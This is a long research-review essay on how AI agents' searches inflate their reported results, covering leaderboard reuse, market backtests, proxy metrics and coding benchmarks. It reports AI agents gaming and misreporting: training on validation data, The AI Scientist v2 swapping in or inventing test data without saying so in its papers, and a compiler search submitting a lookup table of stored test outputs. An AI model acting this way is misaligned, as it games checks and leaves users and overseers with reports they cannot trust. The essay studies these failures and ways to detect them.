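Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. When they tested it against a voting attack adapted to the Ladder, the remaining error was no larger than expected from the best of the same number of random guesses. The Ladder therefore prevents contestants from building on leaked information, but it doesn't remove ordinary selection bias. They prove that no method can remove this bias completely.

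They then rescored 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when participants behave normally.

The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A user who runs five agents against one holdout and compares their results effectively has five accounts.

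### A worked example with one-bit feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a June 2026 study, Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Steven Wu reduce the Ladder's feedback to a single bit. After each query, the agent learns only whether its model beat the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement. To describe the history up to the jth improvement, one therefore only has to say which of the later queries were the other j − 1 improvements. If the agent can make at most T queries, the number of possible histories is

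N = (T − 1) choose (j − 1)

and the margin of error for the model at that improvement is

√( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the allowed risk of error for each improvement. With 5,000 validation cases, at most 50 queries and at most seven improvements, splitting a total risk of 5% equally among the improvements gives δ = 0.05/7.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
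| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

The margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of histories, so fourteen million histories only double it. Even 500 queries would widen the last margin only to 6.0 points. The engineer has to set both limits before the search starts, because stopping when the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

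These margins are too wide to confirm small gains. The validation score must rise by more than 7.1 points for the intervals of the first and seventh models not to overlap. A more precise formula for classification helps when accuracy is high. At 94%, the last interval extends 2.5 points down and 2.0 points up.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Machine learning researchers have long ignored the textbook advice to use a test set only once. Bertran and colleagues review two 2019 studies that looked for the effects of this reuse. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set generally still did better on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, later models, whose designers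 had seen more feedback, should have lost most of their lead.

For more than a hundred Kaggle contests, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public leaderboards, which contestants could consult as they worked, with final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that researchers seldom use all the information in a score. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst who checks only whether a new model is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so the effective number of trials is smaller than the actual number.

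Large test sets also help. If 50 unrelated models all had a true accuracy of 94%, the best score on 5,000 cases would be only about 0.8 points too high. That is a small error when real improvements amount to several points.

### Agents that saw only scores, and agents that had the data

Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI agents also use little of the available information. Agents running Claude Opus improved models on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting incomes from census data. The agents could see validation scores but could not access the validation data, and their prompt included the instructions "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." A second agent then condensed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent received only that prompt and the training data,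 and tried to match the original result.

With a 32-token prompt, the third agent succeeded at 38 of 41 improvements. In one language modelling task, the original agent had made about 30 non-standard choices, but a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its performance. With eight tokens, performance fell sharply. With no prompt, the third agent only matched the original agent's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

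However, the criterion for success was loose. A reproduced model could be up to 5% worse in relative terms, which at 94% accuracy is a loss of 4.7 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small amount of overfitting. The comparison with separate holdout data is stronger evidence, because the agents' validation and holdout results stayed close throughout all eight tasks.

On every task, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents that saw full scores, though there were only three runs of each kind. An engineer can therefore get a useful guarantee by withholding the scores, apparently without making the agent less effective on tasks like these.

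Bertran and colleagues then made overfitting easy by putting the validation data in the agents' workspace and telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels that an agent could memorise. In 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples.

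Changing the prompt, access and data together makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed. But training on the validation set is leakage, and it requires access to the examples, which the software had blocked in the earlier runs.

In the reproduction test, a fresh agent given a 128-token description failed to match the validation result in all 38 overfitted cases and in only six of the other 64. A user could run the same test on a suspicious result without new data, though it might be less sensitive to subtler overfitting.

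### Choosing the final model in MLE-bench

The results from MLE-bench seem less reassuring. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 machine learning competitions. The agents' own validation scores kept rising, while their results on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. The agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if their final solutions had been chosen by test score.

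That figure is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the same test score was used to choose the solution and to decide whether it won a medal. Some of the extra medals would therefore have come from luck in the test data. Some gap would also exist even if the agents had never reused their validation data, since any noisy score sometimes ranks the wrong candidate first. When Toledo and colleagues took the best test result among the three solutions with the highest validation scores, they recovered about ten points. The agents had usually found a good solution and ranked it near the top.

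*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team at Meta, traced much of the problem to unreliable scoring. When agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, performance peaked early and then declined, as in the earlier study. Lucky splits pushed weak solutions to the top, and in some runs a bug produced a perfect score that stopped further progress.

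The researchers then fixed one split for the whole search, hid its labels and did the scoring themselves, and the decline disappeared. After 72 hours the agents ranked 18 to 20 percentile points higher against human contestants than they had with self-reported scores, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Choosing the final solution on a second, unused set was barely better than choosing it on the set that had guided the search, so repeated scoring on one fixed set had done little damage.

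Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise, not overfitting, caused the earlier decline. They use "overfitting" to mean memorising the data, but picking a solution because of a lucky split is still selection bias. Their fix should help users either way. They also warn that true overfitting may appear once agents have more computing power.

### Test scores inside AI scientist systems

A holdout can lose its value even if no agent trains on it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects. Both use a language model to compare finished experiments and pick one to develop or report, and that model could see the test results.

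To measure the effect, the researchers gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged.

| System | Chose the best-validated experiment, original test scores | Chose it after the reversal | Chose the worst-validated experiment after the reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
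| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 49% |

If the systems had ignored the test results, the reversal would have made no difference. Validation and test results rarely conflict so strongly in real experiments, so the usual bias would be smaller. Choosing the best of five also adds only about 1.2 standard errors of luck on average, but these systems choose repeatedly and build on each choice.

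Neither system trained on the test data it was given, but both sometimes replaced that data. Luo and colleagues had added wrong labels, so a model that hadn't seen the test labels could score at most about 70% or 80%. In 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had often used a smaller sample or made up its own data set, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. The operator, not the agent, should therefore run the final test.

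Selective reporting is hard to detect from the finished paper alone. A language model that read only the papers detected it with 53.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing. When the model also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 70%.

### Why markets are harder than benchmarks

The reassuring results come from tasks where good candidates are easy to tell apart. At an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error on 5,000 cases is about 0.4 percentage points, so an improvement of five points is about 12 standard errors. A trading strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would need about 144 years of returns for its average return to be 12 standard errors above zero.

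One-bit feedback therefore protects a trading holdout much less. The counting argument still applies to prices, as long as there is a valid test for a single strategy fixed in advance. With five years of holdout returns, normally distributed errors and the same limits of 50 queries and seven improvements, the margin on the Sharpe ratio is 1.2 for the first strategy and 2.8 for the seventh, so even a holdout Sharpe ratio of 2.5 at the seventh improvement wouldn't rule out that the strategy is worthless.

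Without such limits, a market holdout quickly stops protecting. A Sharpe ratio measured over 2022–2025 has a standard error of 0.5. If our user checks seven independent, worthless strategies on those years and keeps the best, its expected Sharpe ratio over that period is 0.68, about the same as the index fund's 0.67.

She can't easily get more data, either. Hundreds of shares add far fewer independent observations than their number suggests, because they tend to rise and fall together. Recht and colleagues could collect new images by repeating an old procedure, but nobody can collect a second set of share prices for 2022–2025.

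The guarantees for classification also depend on future cases coming from the same population as the holdout. Accuracy fell on the new image sets even though the researchers had tried to recreate the old ones, and markets can change much more. Even a clean holdout from 2022–2025 only measures how a strategy did in those years, and interest rates, regulations and competitors may be different in 2027.

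Finally, our user already knows how shares did in 2022–2025, which can influence the strategies she suggests. Researchers also go back to the same years, as Gençay did when his November study used the same holdout years as his August study. This is unlikely to have changed his conclusion, because reuse tends to make strategies look better and most of his still did badly.

### Splitting data by time

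Random splits, which work for images, can leak information when the data are prices. Suppose a model predicts each share's return over the next 20 trading days, and the analyst assigns days at random to five groups for cross-validation. About 96% of the test days will have a neighbouring day in the training data. The outcomes of two neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 days of returns, so the training data will include most of the returns that the model is tested on.

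Purging, which López de Prado popularised in finance, removes every training observation whose outcome period overlaps with a test outcome. With a one-year test block in the middle of five years of data, it drops about 20 trading days on each side, or 4% of the training data. Analysts often leave a further gap, called an embargo, after the test block because indicators such as a 50-day average still contain prices from the test period.

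A walk-forward test goes further by training only on data from before each test period. An agent could fit a strategy on 2017–2019 and test it on 2020, then refit on 2017–2020 and test on 2021, and so on. The test years together form one record. This resembles how a trader would have used the strategy, but the early fits have little data and the record covers only one path through history.

Both methods prevent leakage within a single trial, but neither corrects for the number of trials. If an agent runs a hundred walk-forward tests and reports the best, selection inflates that score as much as it would inflate the best of a hundred ordinary backtests of the same length. Once the agent revises its strategy in response to its 2021 result, 2021 is in-sample, even though the code still labels it a test year.

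### Holdouts that the model has already read about

A holdout can also be compromised before the first query. A language model trained on data up to early 2026 has probably learned which companies and industries did well in 2022–2025. If it is asked to build a strategy from 2017–2021 data, it might favour makers of AI chips and explain the choice with facts available in 2021. The backtest would contain no prices from after 2021, but the strategy would probably do very well on a 2022–2025 holdout. A trial ledger wouldn't reveal the problem, because the information came from the model's training.

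Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that such memories would bypass both their restrictions on information. They argue that memorisation was probably not important in their experiments, because the agents improved gradually and very short prompts failed. But for most of their tasks, they made the validation and holdout sets by randomly splitting a standard public test set. If the model had absorbed information about that test set, its scores on both halves would rise and the gap between them would stay small. Luo and colleagues consider contamination almost inevitable with existing data sets, so they invented a new classification task for their tests.

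Contamination of a holdout matters less when an agent fails on it. GPT-4.1's training data may have included text about much of Gençay's 2022–2025 holdout period, but its best strategy still did badly there. If the strategy had done well, memory of that period would have been a possible explanation.

Removing company names and dates makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a famous crash from the shape of the prices. Restricting the agent to fixed numerical indicators gives it fewer ways to use remembered facts, though it can still choose indicators because it has read that they worked well.

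Data from after the model's training ended are safer, but a new model has only a few months of such data, too little to judge a strategy. An older model has a longer clean period but weaker abilities. If its training ended in December 2021, the four years 2022–2025 would be new to the model, but the user who reads its results would already know about them.

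## What if the metric was itself chosen because it looked good in the past?

Trial ledgers, replays and holdouts don't test the user's choice of goal, which she may have made by searching past data. Suppose a firm wants customers to stay for years, which a two-week experiment can't measure. It searches its past A/B tests for the short-term metric, such as visits per week, whose changes correlated best with changes in retention, and tells an agent to raise that metric. Technology firms call the long-term outcome the north star and the short-term stand-in a proxy metric.

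### Twenty metrics and thirty experiments

Suppose the firm compares 20 metrics across 30 past experiments, and none of the metrics is related to retention. Each experiment gives an estimated effect on each metric and on retention. Across n experiments, the correlation between two unrelated sets of effects has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.19 here. The strongest of the 20 correlations, positive or negative, averages about 0.4 in size. For a single metric chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.36 would be significant at the 5% level, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 reaches that level.

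Even if the agent then raises the metric, confirms the gain on new customers and reports every trial, retention will stay the same.

With 300 experiments, the best correlation by chance would be only about 0.12, but few firms have run that many experiments for long enough to measure retention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that many organisations have too few. Long experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams usually end a test early when its effect is very large or very bad.

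### Noise that the metric and the outcome share

More experiments reduce the error that comes from luck in a small sample, but some error remains however many the firm has run. Keen customers visit more often and remain customers for longer. If chance puts a few more of them in the group that sees the new version, visits and retention will both look better in that group, even if the new version does nothing. The estimated effects on visits and retention therefore rise and fall together from one experiment to the next.

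Let r be the correlation between the true effects on the metric and on retention, and e the correlation between their errors. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the variation in measured effects that come from true effects, for the metric and for retention, then

measured correlation = r × √(s₁s₂) + e × √((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂))

If none of the tested changes had any effect, both shares are zero and the measured correlation is e. Running more experiments would only give a more precise estimate of e. Larger experiments help because they raise s₁ and s₂.

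Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with simulated data in which r is 0.2, e is 0.7 and a third of the variation is real. The measured correlation is about 0.53. They call the example exaggerated, but in their data from a Google recommendation system, many of the metrics had errors that correlated at about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome.

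The shared noise can even hide a harmful metric. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. Customers who click more also buy more, so the errors in measuring clicks and purchases are positively correlated. But a change that makes headlines more misleading raises clicks and lowers purchases. In small experiments, the correlated errors can outweigh this negative relationship and make clicks look like a good metric.

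Bibaut and colleagues measured the distortion in 96 comparisons at Netflix. With a million customers per experiment, the slope relating the long-term metric to the short-term one was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction subtracts the covariance that noise alone would produce, which a firm with millions of customers can estimate accurately. The correction reduced the median error by about 63%. However, they measured error against their own corrected estimates from the full experiments, so the test mainly shows that the method gives consistent answers at different sample sizes.

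### Does removing the noise give a better choice?

Tripuraneni and colleagues also remove the shared noise, then look for the mix of metrics whose measured effect best tracks the true long-term effect. For a single metric, they define quality as

quality = r / √(1 + error variance / variance of true effects)

Finding the best mix of metrics is mathematically the same problem as finding the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. A metric's link to the long-term outcome corresponds to an asset's return, and its variance corresponds to the asset's risk. The best mix favours metrics with little noise when the new experiment is small, and noisier metrics that are closer to the real goal when it is large.

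They tested the method on 307 A/B tests, choosing the weights on three quarters of the tests and scoring them on the rest. The mix had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. Even 0.302 is low, since under their model the measured effect on the mix would have the same sign as the true long-term effect only about 60% of the time, though agreement would be better among tests with clear results. They also started from just three metrics picked by experts, so they did much less searching than our firm did.

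In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) questions whether removing the noise helps a firm choose a metric at all. The data came from 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, with 69 candidate metrics and short-term profit as the north star. About 10% of the variation in measured profit effects was real, compared with about 76% for the median candidate. With these two percentages, the formula above gives the noise correlation e a weight of 0.46 and the true correlation r a weight of 0.28.

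An example from the paper shows how subtracting the noise can make metrics harder to rank. Metric A has a true covariance with the north star of 1.0 and a noise covariance of 1.0, while metric B has 0.8 and 0.4. The measured totals are 2.0 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. Subtracting the noise reduces A's lead to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so the firm would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

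The example depends on the better metric also having more shared noise. To check this at Zalando, Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves, which therefore shared no noise, and compared a metric's effect in one half with the effect on profit in the other. Metrics that did well on this test also tended to have high noise correlations (a rank correlation of 0.65). In simulations based on these data, the raw correlation ranked a pair of metrics correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction and 85% for a mild one that adjusts only for the noise in the candidate metric. The methods ranked similarly on held-out experiments, although no single difference from the raw correlation was significant.

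This resembles the optimizer's curse, where a correction can give a more accurate estimate of the winner's value without improving the choice. A firm with data like Zalando's could choose its metric by the raw correlation, but it should use a corrected figure to forecast what raising that metric will achieve. In the clickbait case, where noise and true effects point in opposite directions, the firm needs the correction both to choose the metric and to make the forecast.

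The Zalando data also held less information than 262 experiments suggest. For each candidate metric, Provenzano calculates an effective number of experiments from how far each experiment's effect on the metric lies from the average, so a few extreme experiments can make the number small. The median candidate had about ten. Even 262 experiments with normally distributed effects would count as only about 87 by this measure, but ten is still far fewer.

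Checking a metric on the same customers whose data was used to choose it makes these problems hard to see. When Provenzano used the same customers to decide on a launch and to measure its payoff, the raw correlation's score in held-out experiments rose from 0.249 to 0.562. Doing the same in simulated tests with no effects made all 69 metrics appear to work. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid this by splitting each experiment into parts. They apply a launch rule to all parts but one, measure the payoff on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. On 123 past tests at Netflix, a new rule had an estimated payoff 33% higher than the old one, and the company adopted it. Splitting removes the bias that comes from judging a launch on its own data, but not the selection bias that comes from comparing many rules.

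### When the agent pushes the metric

Even if the firm has found a real relationship, it may not hold if the agent finds ways to raise the metric that are quite different from the changes people tested in the past.

One expert at the workshop described such a case. A firm finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. It then sends customers a notification every 7 days, which raises 7-day engagement without making anyone more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. An agent told to raise 7-day engagement would have good reason to do the same.

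The experts generally agreed that a proxy works well only for the kind of change the firm learned it from. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists what must stay the same when a firm applies a model from past customers to a new experiment: the mix of customers and their short-term behaviour, the relationship between that behaviour and the outcome, and the kinds of change under test. Giving an agent the metric as a target alters the kinds of change under test and may alter the others.

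Clean data don't solve this either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average, the past data come from randomised treatment, and the analyst chooses an action with one set of data and evaluates it with another. The model predicts at least half of the maximum outcome for the action that looks best, but the true outcome is zero. This happens because the model's errors are in areas with few past cases, and choosing the highest prediction selects an action from those areas.

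For ordinary product changes, the evidence is more reassuring. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a check of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day outcome 95% of the time. When the early prediction favoured a launch, the later outcome supported it 79% of the time. These figures imply that the early prediction favoured a launch in at most about a quarter of cases, so most of the agreement was on changes that should not launch. Sixty-three days is also short for a firm that cares about results over years.

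Most of the workshop's experts thought that effects rarely change sign over time. The exceptions they listed include pricing, aggressive monetisation in games and changes to content quality. Facebook switched off its filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. An agent that searches widely for any way to raise a short-term metric seems more likely to find such exceptions than a team working on ordinary improvements.

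A firm can limit the damage by continuing to measure the north star. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives how much weight to give each metric when deciding on a launch. The proxy gets more weight when the true effects of experiments on it have closely tracked their true effects on the north star. This weighting protects the firm only if its new experiments resemble the ones used to set the weights.

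### Targets copied from winners

Thresholds can come from a search too. Suppose 100 funds all have a true average return of 7% a year, with a volatility of 15% and independent results. Over ten years, the best of them will average about 19% a year by luck. A user who reads about that fund might tell her agent to find a strategy that returns 19% a year, although the expected return of every fund is still 7%.

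A strategy as good as those funds has a 3.7% chance of reaching 19% in a five-year backtest. The high target mostly protects her from luck if the agent makes only one attempt. But because the target is unrealistic, an agent that keeps trying until a strategy passes will need about 27 independent attempts on average, and the strategy it returns will still have a true return of 7%.

Online experiments can inflate targets in the same way. If 100 changes to a website each truly raise sales by 0.5%, and each experiment measures the effect with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about 17 will show a significant gain, and those gains will average 1.25%. A firm that launches those 17 changes and adds up their measured gains will report a total of 21%, when the true total is about 8%.

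Researchers call this the winner's curse. Lee and Shen (2018) study it in large-scale A/B testing in *Winner's Curse*. According to *MUSE* (2025), they propose estimators that adjust the total estimated effect for having counted only significant experiments. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, Andrew Gelman discusses Shen's Airbnb blog post on the method and recommends a multilevel model instead, which is another form of shrinkage. The Amazon paper *Overcoming the winner’s curse* (2024) finds that the usual totals can substantially overstate what a product team has achieved and lead to misdirected budgets, and that a Bayesian estimate avoids this if its prior is correct.

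Published successes seem to be inflated even more. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of four popular website ideas, such as rounded buttons and faster pages, with a median of 2.4 million users each. All eight effects were substantially smaller than originally reported. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. An agent told to match one of the original results would probably have to find a fluke. Even these experiments were too small to measure revenue per user in a practical amount of time, so Kohavi and colleagues had to use proxies such as click-through rates.

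### Asking again until the answer pleases

A user can also select among answers. Suppose an agent fully corrects for its own search, so that each run has a true 5% chance of a false finding. If the user rewords the request after every disappointing answer, for up to five runs in total, her chance of ending up with a false finding is 23% if the runs are independent, and usually lower if they overlap.

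Rewording the request isn't selection if she would have done it even after an answer she liked, because then the result didn't influence her decision to run the agent again. The first request may have been ambiguous, for example, or the agent may have analysed the wrong customers. But people are poor judges afterwards of whether they would have reworded a request anyway. A disappointing result is a good reason to look for mistakes, and people rarely look as hard when a result pleases them.

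### Why the agent's record doesn't count these choices

A trial ledger leaves out the rewordings unless it covers every session, and even then it leaves out the 20 metrics that somebody compared in a spreadsheet last year. Replays leave out those metrics too, because every replay starts from the same prompt.

Adding the missing choices to the trial count wouldn't be right either, because the two searches inflate different numbers. The agent searches for changes that raise the metric, which inflates the measured gain, while the firm searched 20 candidate metrics, which inflates how much retention appears to rise with the chosen one. Suppose the agent's best change raised the metric by 2%, and past experiments suggest that retention rises by half a point for each percentage point of the metric. The firm then expects retention to rise by one point. If luck doubled the measured gain and selection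 made the retention estimate five times too large, the true rise is 0.1 points. With a perfect ledger, the firm could correct the measured gain, but it would still expect retention to rise by half a point.

The ledger also doesn't show where a threshold came from. A user might choose a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 because it is the lowest that would persuade her to leave her index fund, or because the best fund she could find had achieved it. The agent would run the same trials in both cases.

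### Treating the stated goal as evidence

In one approach from AI safety research, the agent considers why the user chose this goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) starts with a designer who knows roughly what she wants but has to write it as a reward function, a formula that scores an agent's behaviour. The paper calls this formula a proxy and treats it as evidence about the true reward.

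The agent uses Bayes' rule, starting with a prior over possible true rewards and computing how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy under each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment, the setting they had in mind. The proxy is therefore good evidence about the true reward in situations that occurred there, but weak evidence about it in others. If a designer tunes a delivery robot's reward on dry streets, the lack of a penalty for driving on ice doesn't mean she is happy for the robot to drive on ice.

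An agent that reasons this way considers a range of possible true rewards instead of one. In unfamiliar situations these rewards differ, so the agent acts cautiously. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the agent can also ask the user about the situations it is most uncertain about, and that the original experiments showed less reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the proxy without serving the designer's purpose.

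For our firm, the past experiments are the training environment. Suppose the agent has two ways to raise 7-day engagement. A clearer sign-up page, similar to changes the firm has tested, raises it by 1%. A notification on the seventh day raises it by 5%, but no past experiment included anything similar. An agent that takes the metric literally chooses the notification. An agent using inverse reward design would favour the sign-up page, or ask whether the firm cares about visits for their own sake and propose a longer test of the notification.

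However, the standard assumption gives the firm too much credit. It assumes that the designer chooses a proxy based on what it truly achieves, with some error. The firm chose based on a noisy correlation, so the agent should ask how likely the firm was to pick this metric that way. The table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that the true correlations with retention are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, that the firm picked the metric with the highest measured correlation out of 20, and that the errors are unrelated.

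| What the firm based its choice on | Average true correlation of the chosen metric |
| --- | --- |
| The true correlations | 0.37 |
| Measured correlations from 30 experiments | 0.27 |
| Measured correlations from 10 experiments | 0.19 |
| Nothing (a random pick) | 0 |

If the firm had only ten experiments, an agent that assumes the firm's choice of metric was well informed will trust the metric about twice as much as it should. Shared noise would lower the figures further, unless the better metrics also have more shared noise, as at Zalando.

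To make this correction, the agent needs to know several things about the search:

- the outcome that the firm compared the metrics with
- the metrics it considered, including those it rejected
- the number and size of the past experiments, and the kinds of change they tested
- the winning metric's measured correlation, and how much of it shared noise could explain

Shrinkage uses the winning metric's measured correlation but not the number of metrics tried. With the same prior, a winner that scored 0.4 over 30 experiments has an estimated true correlation of 0.21. The agent can still use the rejected metrics' scores to check that prior.

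The same reasoning applies to thresholds and reruns. If a user copies a target of 19% a year from the best fund, that is evidence that she wants a very good return, but hardly any evidence that such a return is available. If the agent finds nothing that meets the target, it could report the best result it found and explain the shortfall instead of searching until something passes. If she rewords the same request for a fifth time, that suggests the earlier answers disappointed her. The agent would have to see those answers and ask her about them to tell whether they were wrong or just unwelcome.

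Inverse reward design requires knowing which proxies the designer could have chosen and how an agent would behave under each. A user can rarely list every metric she considered, and she may not remember why she dropped some of them. An agent that cautiously avoids whatever past experiments didn't cover will also pass over good new ideas along with the tricks.

The first item on the list is the easiest for her to supply. Suppose the firm tells the agent that it wants long-term retention, and that it picked 7-day engagement because this correlated with retention in 30 experiments. The agent then doesn't have to infer the goal from the metric. It still can't measure long-term retention in two weeks, but it has reason to doubt that the firm wants a notification sent every seventh day.

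## Which of finance's corrections carry over to other goals given to agents?

Gençay argues that when any agent searches for solutions and reports its own best result, that result is inflated in the same way as in a trading search, and he offers his trial ledger as a general remedy. Whether a correction works outside finance depends on what makes the past score misleading there. The table shows whether each of six corrections carries over to three goals: a program that has to pass a set of tests, a product metric that an agent raises through experiments, and a ranked list of scientific hypotheses.

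| Correction | What must hold | Program that passes tests | Product metric | List of hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting trials | Software can record every candidate, and scores contain luck | Not at all, because luck is a small part of the problem | Whole | Whole, including failed and abandoned tests |
| A hurdle that rises with the count | The user can estimate the noise | Not at all | Whole, or replaced by shrinkage | Altered: a limit on the share of false findings |
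| Holdout | Fresh data from the conditions that matter, out of the agent's reach | Altered: hidden tests that combine features | Whole: a new experiment on new customers | Whole, if someone can collect new data |
| Preregistration | The deciding data don't exist yet, or the agent can't reach them | Altered: specification and hidden tests fixed first | Whole | Weak on existing data |
| Minimum amount of data | More data reduce the error | Altered: variety matters more than number | Whole | Whole |
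| Causal reason | Someone can check the reason without using the score | Stronger than in finance | Altered: an experiment on the proposed cause | Altered: new predictions that could fail |

Most of these corrections also assume that conditions stay the same, which is a safer assumption for code than for markets. The rules of a programming language don't change when somebody writes a compiler, whereas investors can make a profitable pattern disappear by trading on it. Product metrics fall in between, since customers get used to new features.

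### Programs written to fit their tests

The agent writes the program to fit the tests, and running the same program twice usually gives the same results. The program's score therefore isn't a random draw around its true quality, and no formula based on the number of trials gives the right discount for that score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem directly by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

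The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer hidden ones. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

In the most extreme case, a search for a C compiler first produced a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a 2,900-line lookup table instead, which returned stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The lookup table would have been just as useless if it had been the agent's only attempt, so a correction for the number of trials would have addressed the wrong problem. A full record of the search would still have helped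 the user, because it would have included the discarded compiler.

Any hidden test, even one picked at random from the visible set, would have exposed the lookup table. Random picks would not have exposed the more common failure, in which each feature works alone but not with the others. In finance the holdout is more data of the same kind, but for code the hidden tests should therefore resemble the way people will use the program.

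Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. Combining features is harder than building each one, so an agent that isn't exploiting the tests will also show a gap, and their own review of the programs found that deliberate exploits were rare. The user needs hidden tests whatever causes the gap.

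Easier remedies had mixed results. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so its improvement equals about three tests. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. In an earlier study by the same team, agents reviewed their own work for signs of gaming. In the best settings, this lowered the share of graphics-chip code optimisations that raised only the visible score from 79% to about 60%. On a second benchmark, one of those settings raised the share from 44% to 65%.

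Having many tests doesn't guarantee variety. Claude Opus 4.6 built another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs but only 83% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Most of the failures were on invalid programs, which a compiler should reject, and the standard collection contained only valid ones.

Asking for a causal reason works better in programming than in finance, where strategies with a published explanation lasted no longer than others. A reviewer can read a program's source code to see why it passes a test. A reviewer who opened the 2,900-line file would soon see the stored answers, but would struggle to find a missing connection between features in 30,000 lines of plausible code.

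### Changes to a product

A firm that runs experiments can estimate the noise in its measurements and recruit new customers, so most of finance's corrections apply to it directly. In *SAGE* (2026), an agent improves the prompts of a live product in cycles. In each cycle, the version with the largest measured gain is promoted, and that gain was originally treated as the version's true effect. *SAGE* corrects this with shrinkage. The noise in its data was larger than the spread of true effects, so the correction removes more than half of a typical winner's measured lead over the average version.

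Repeating an experiment on new customers would avoid the selection bias, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes large replications as prohibitively expensive. A firm could therefore shrink every estimate and repeat only the experiments behind its most important decisions.

Mistakes can also build on each other, because each change an agent adopts becomes the starting point for the next one. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) proposes a strict rule for adopting changes. The agent must finalize its candidate before anyone opens the data used to judge it. The candidate must then beat the current version by a preset margin in every setting the user named, and the evidence required depends on how many candidates came before it and how many passed.

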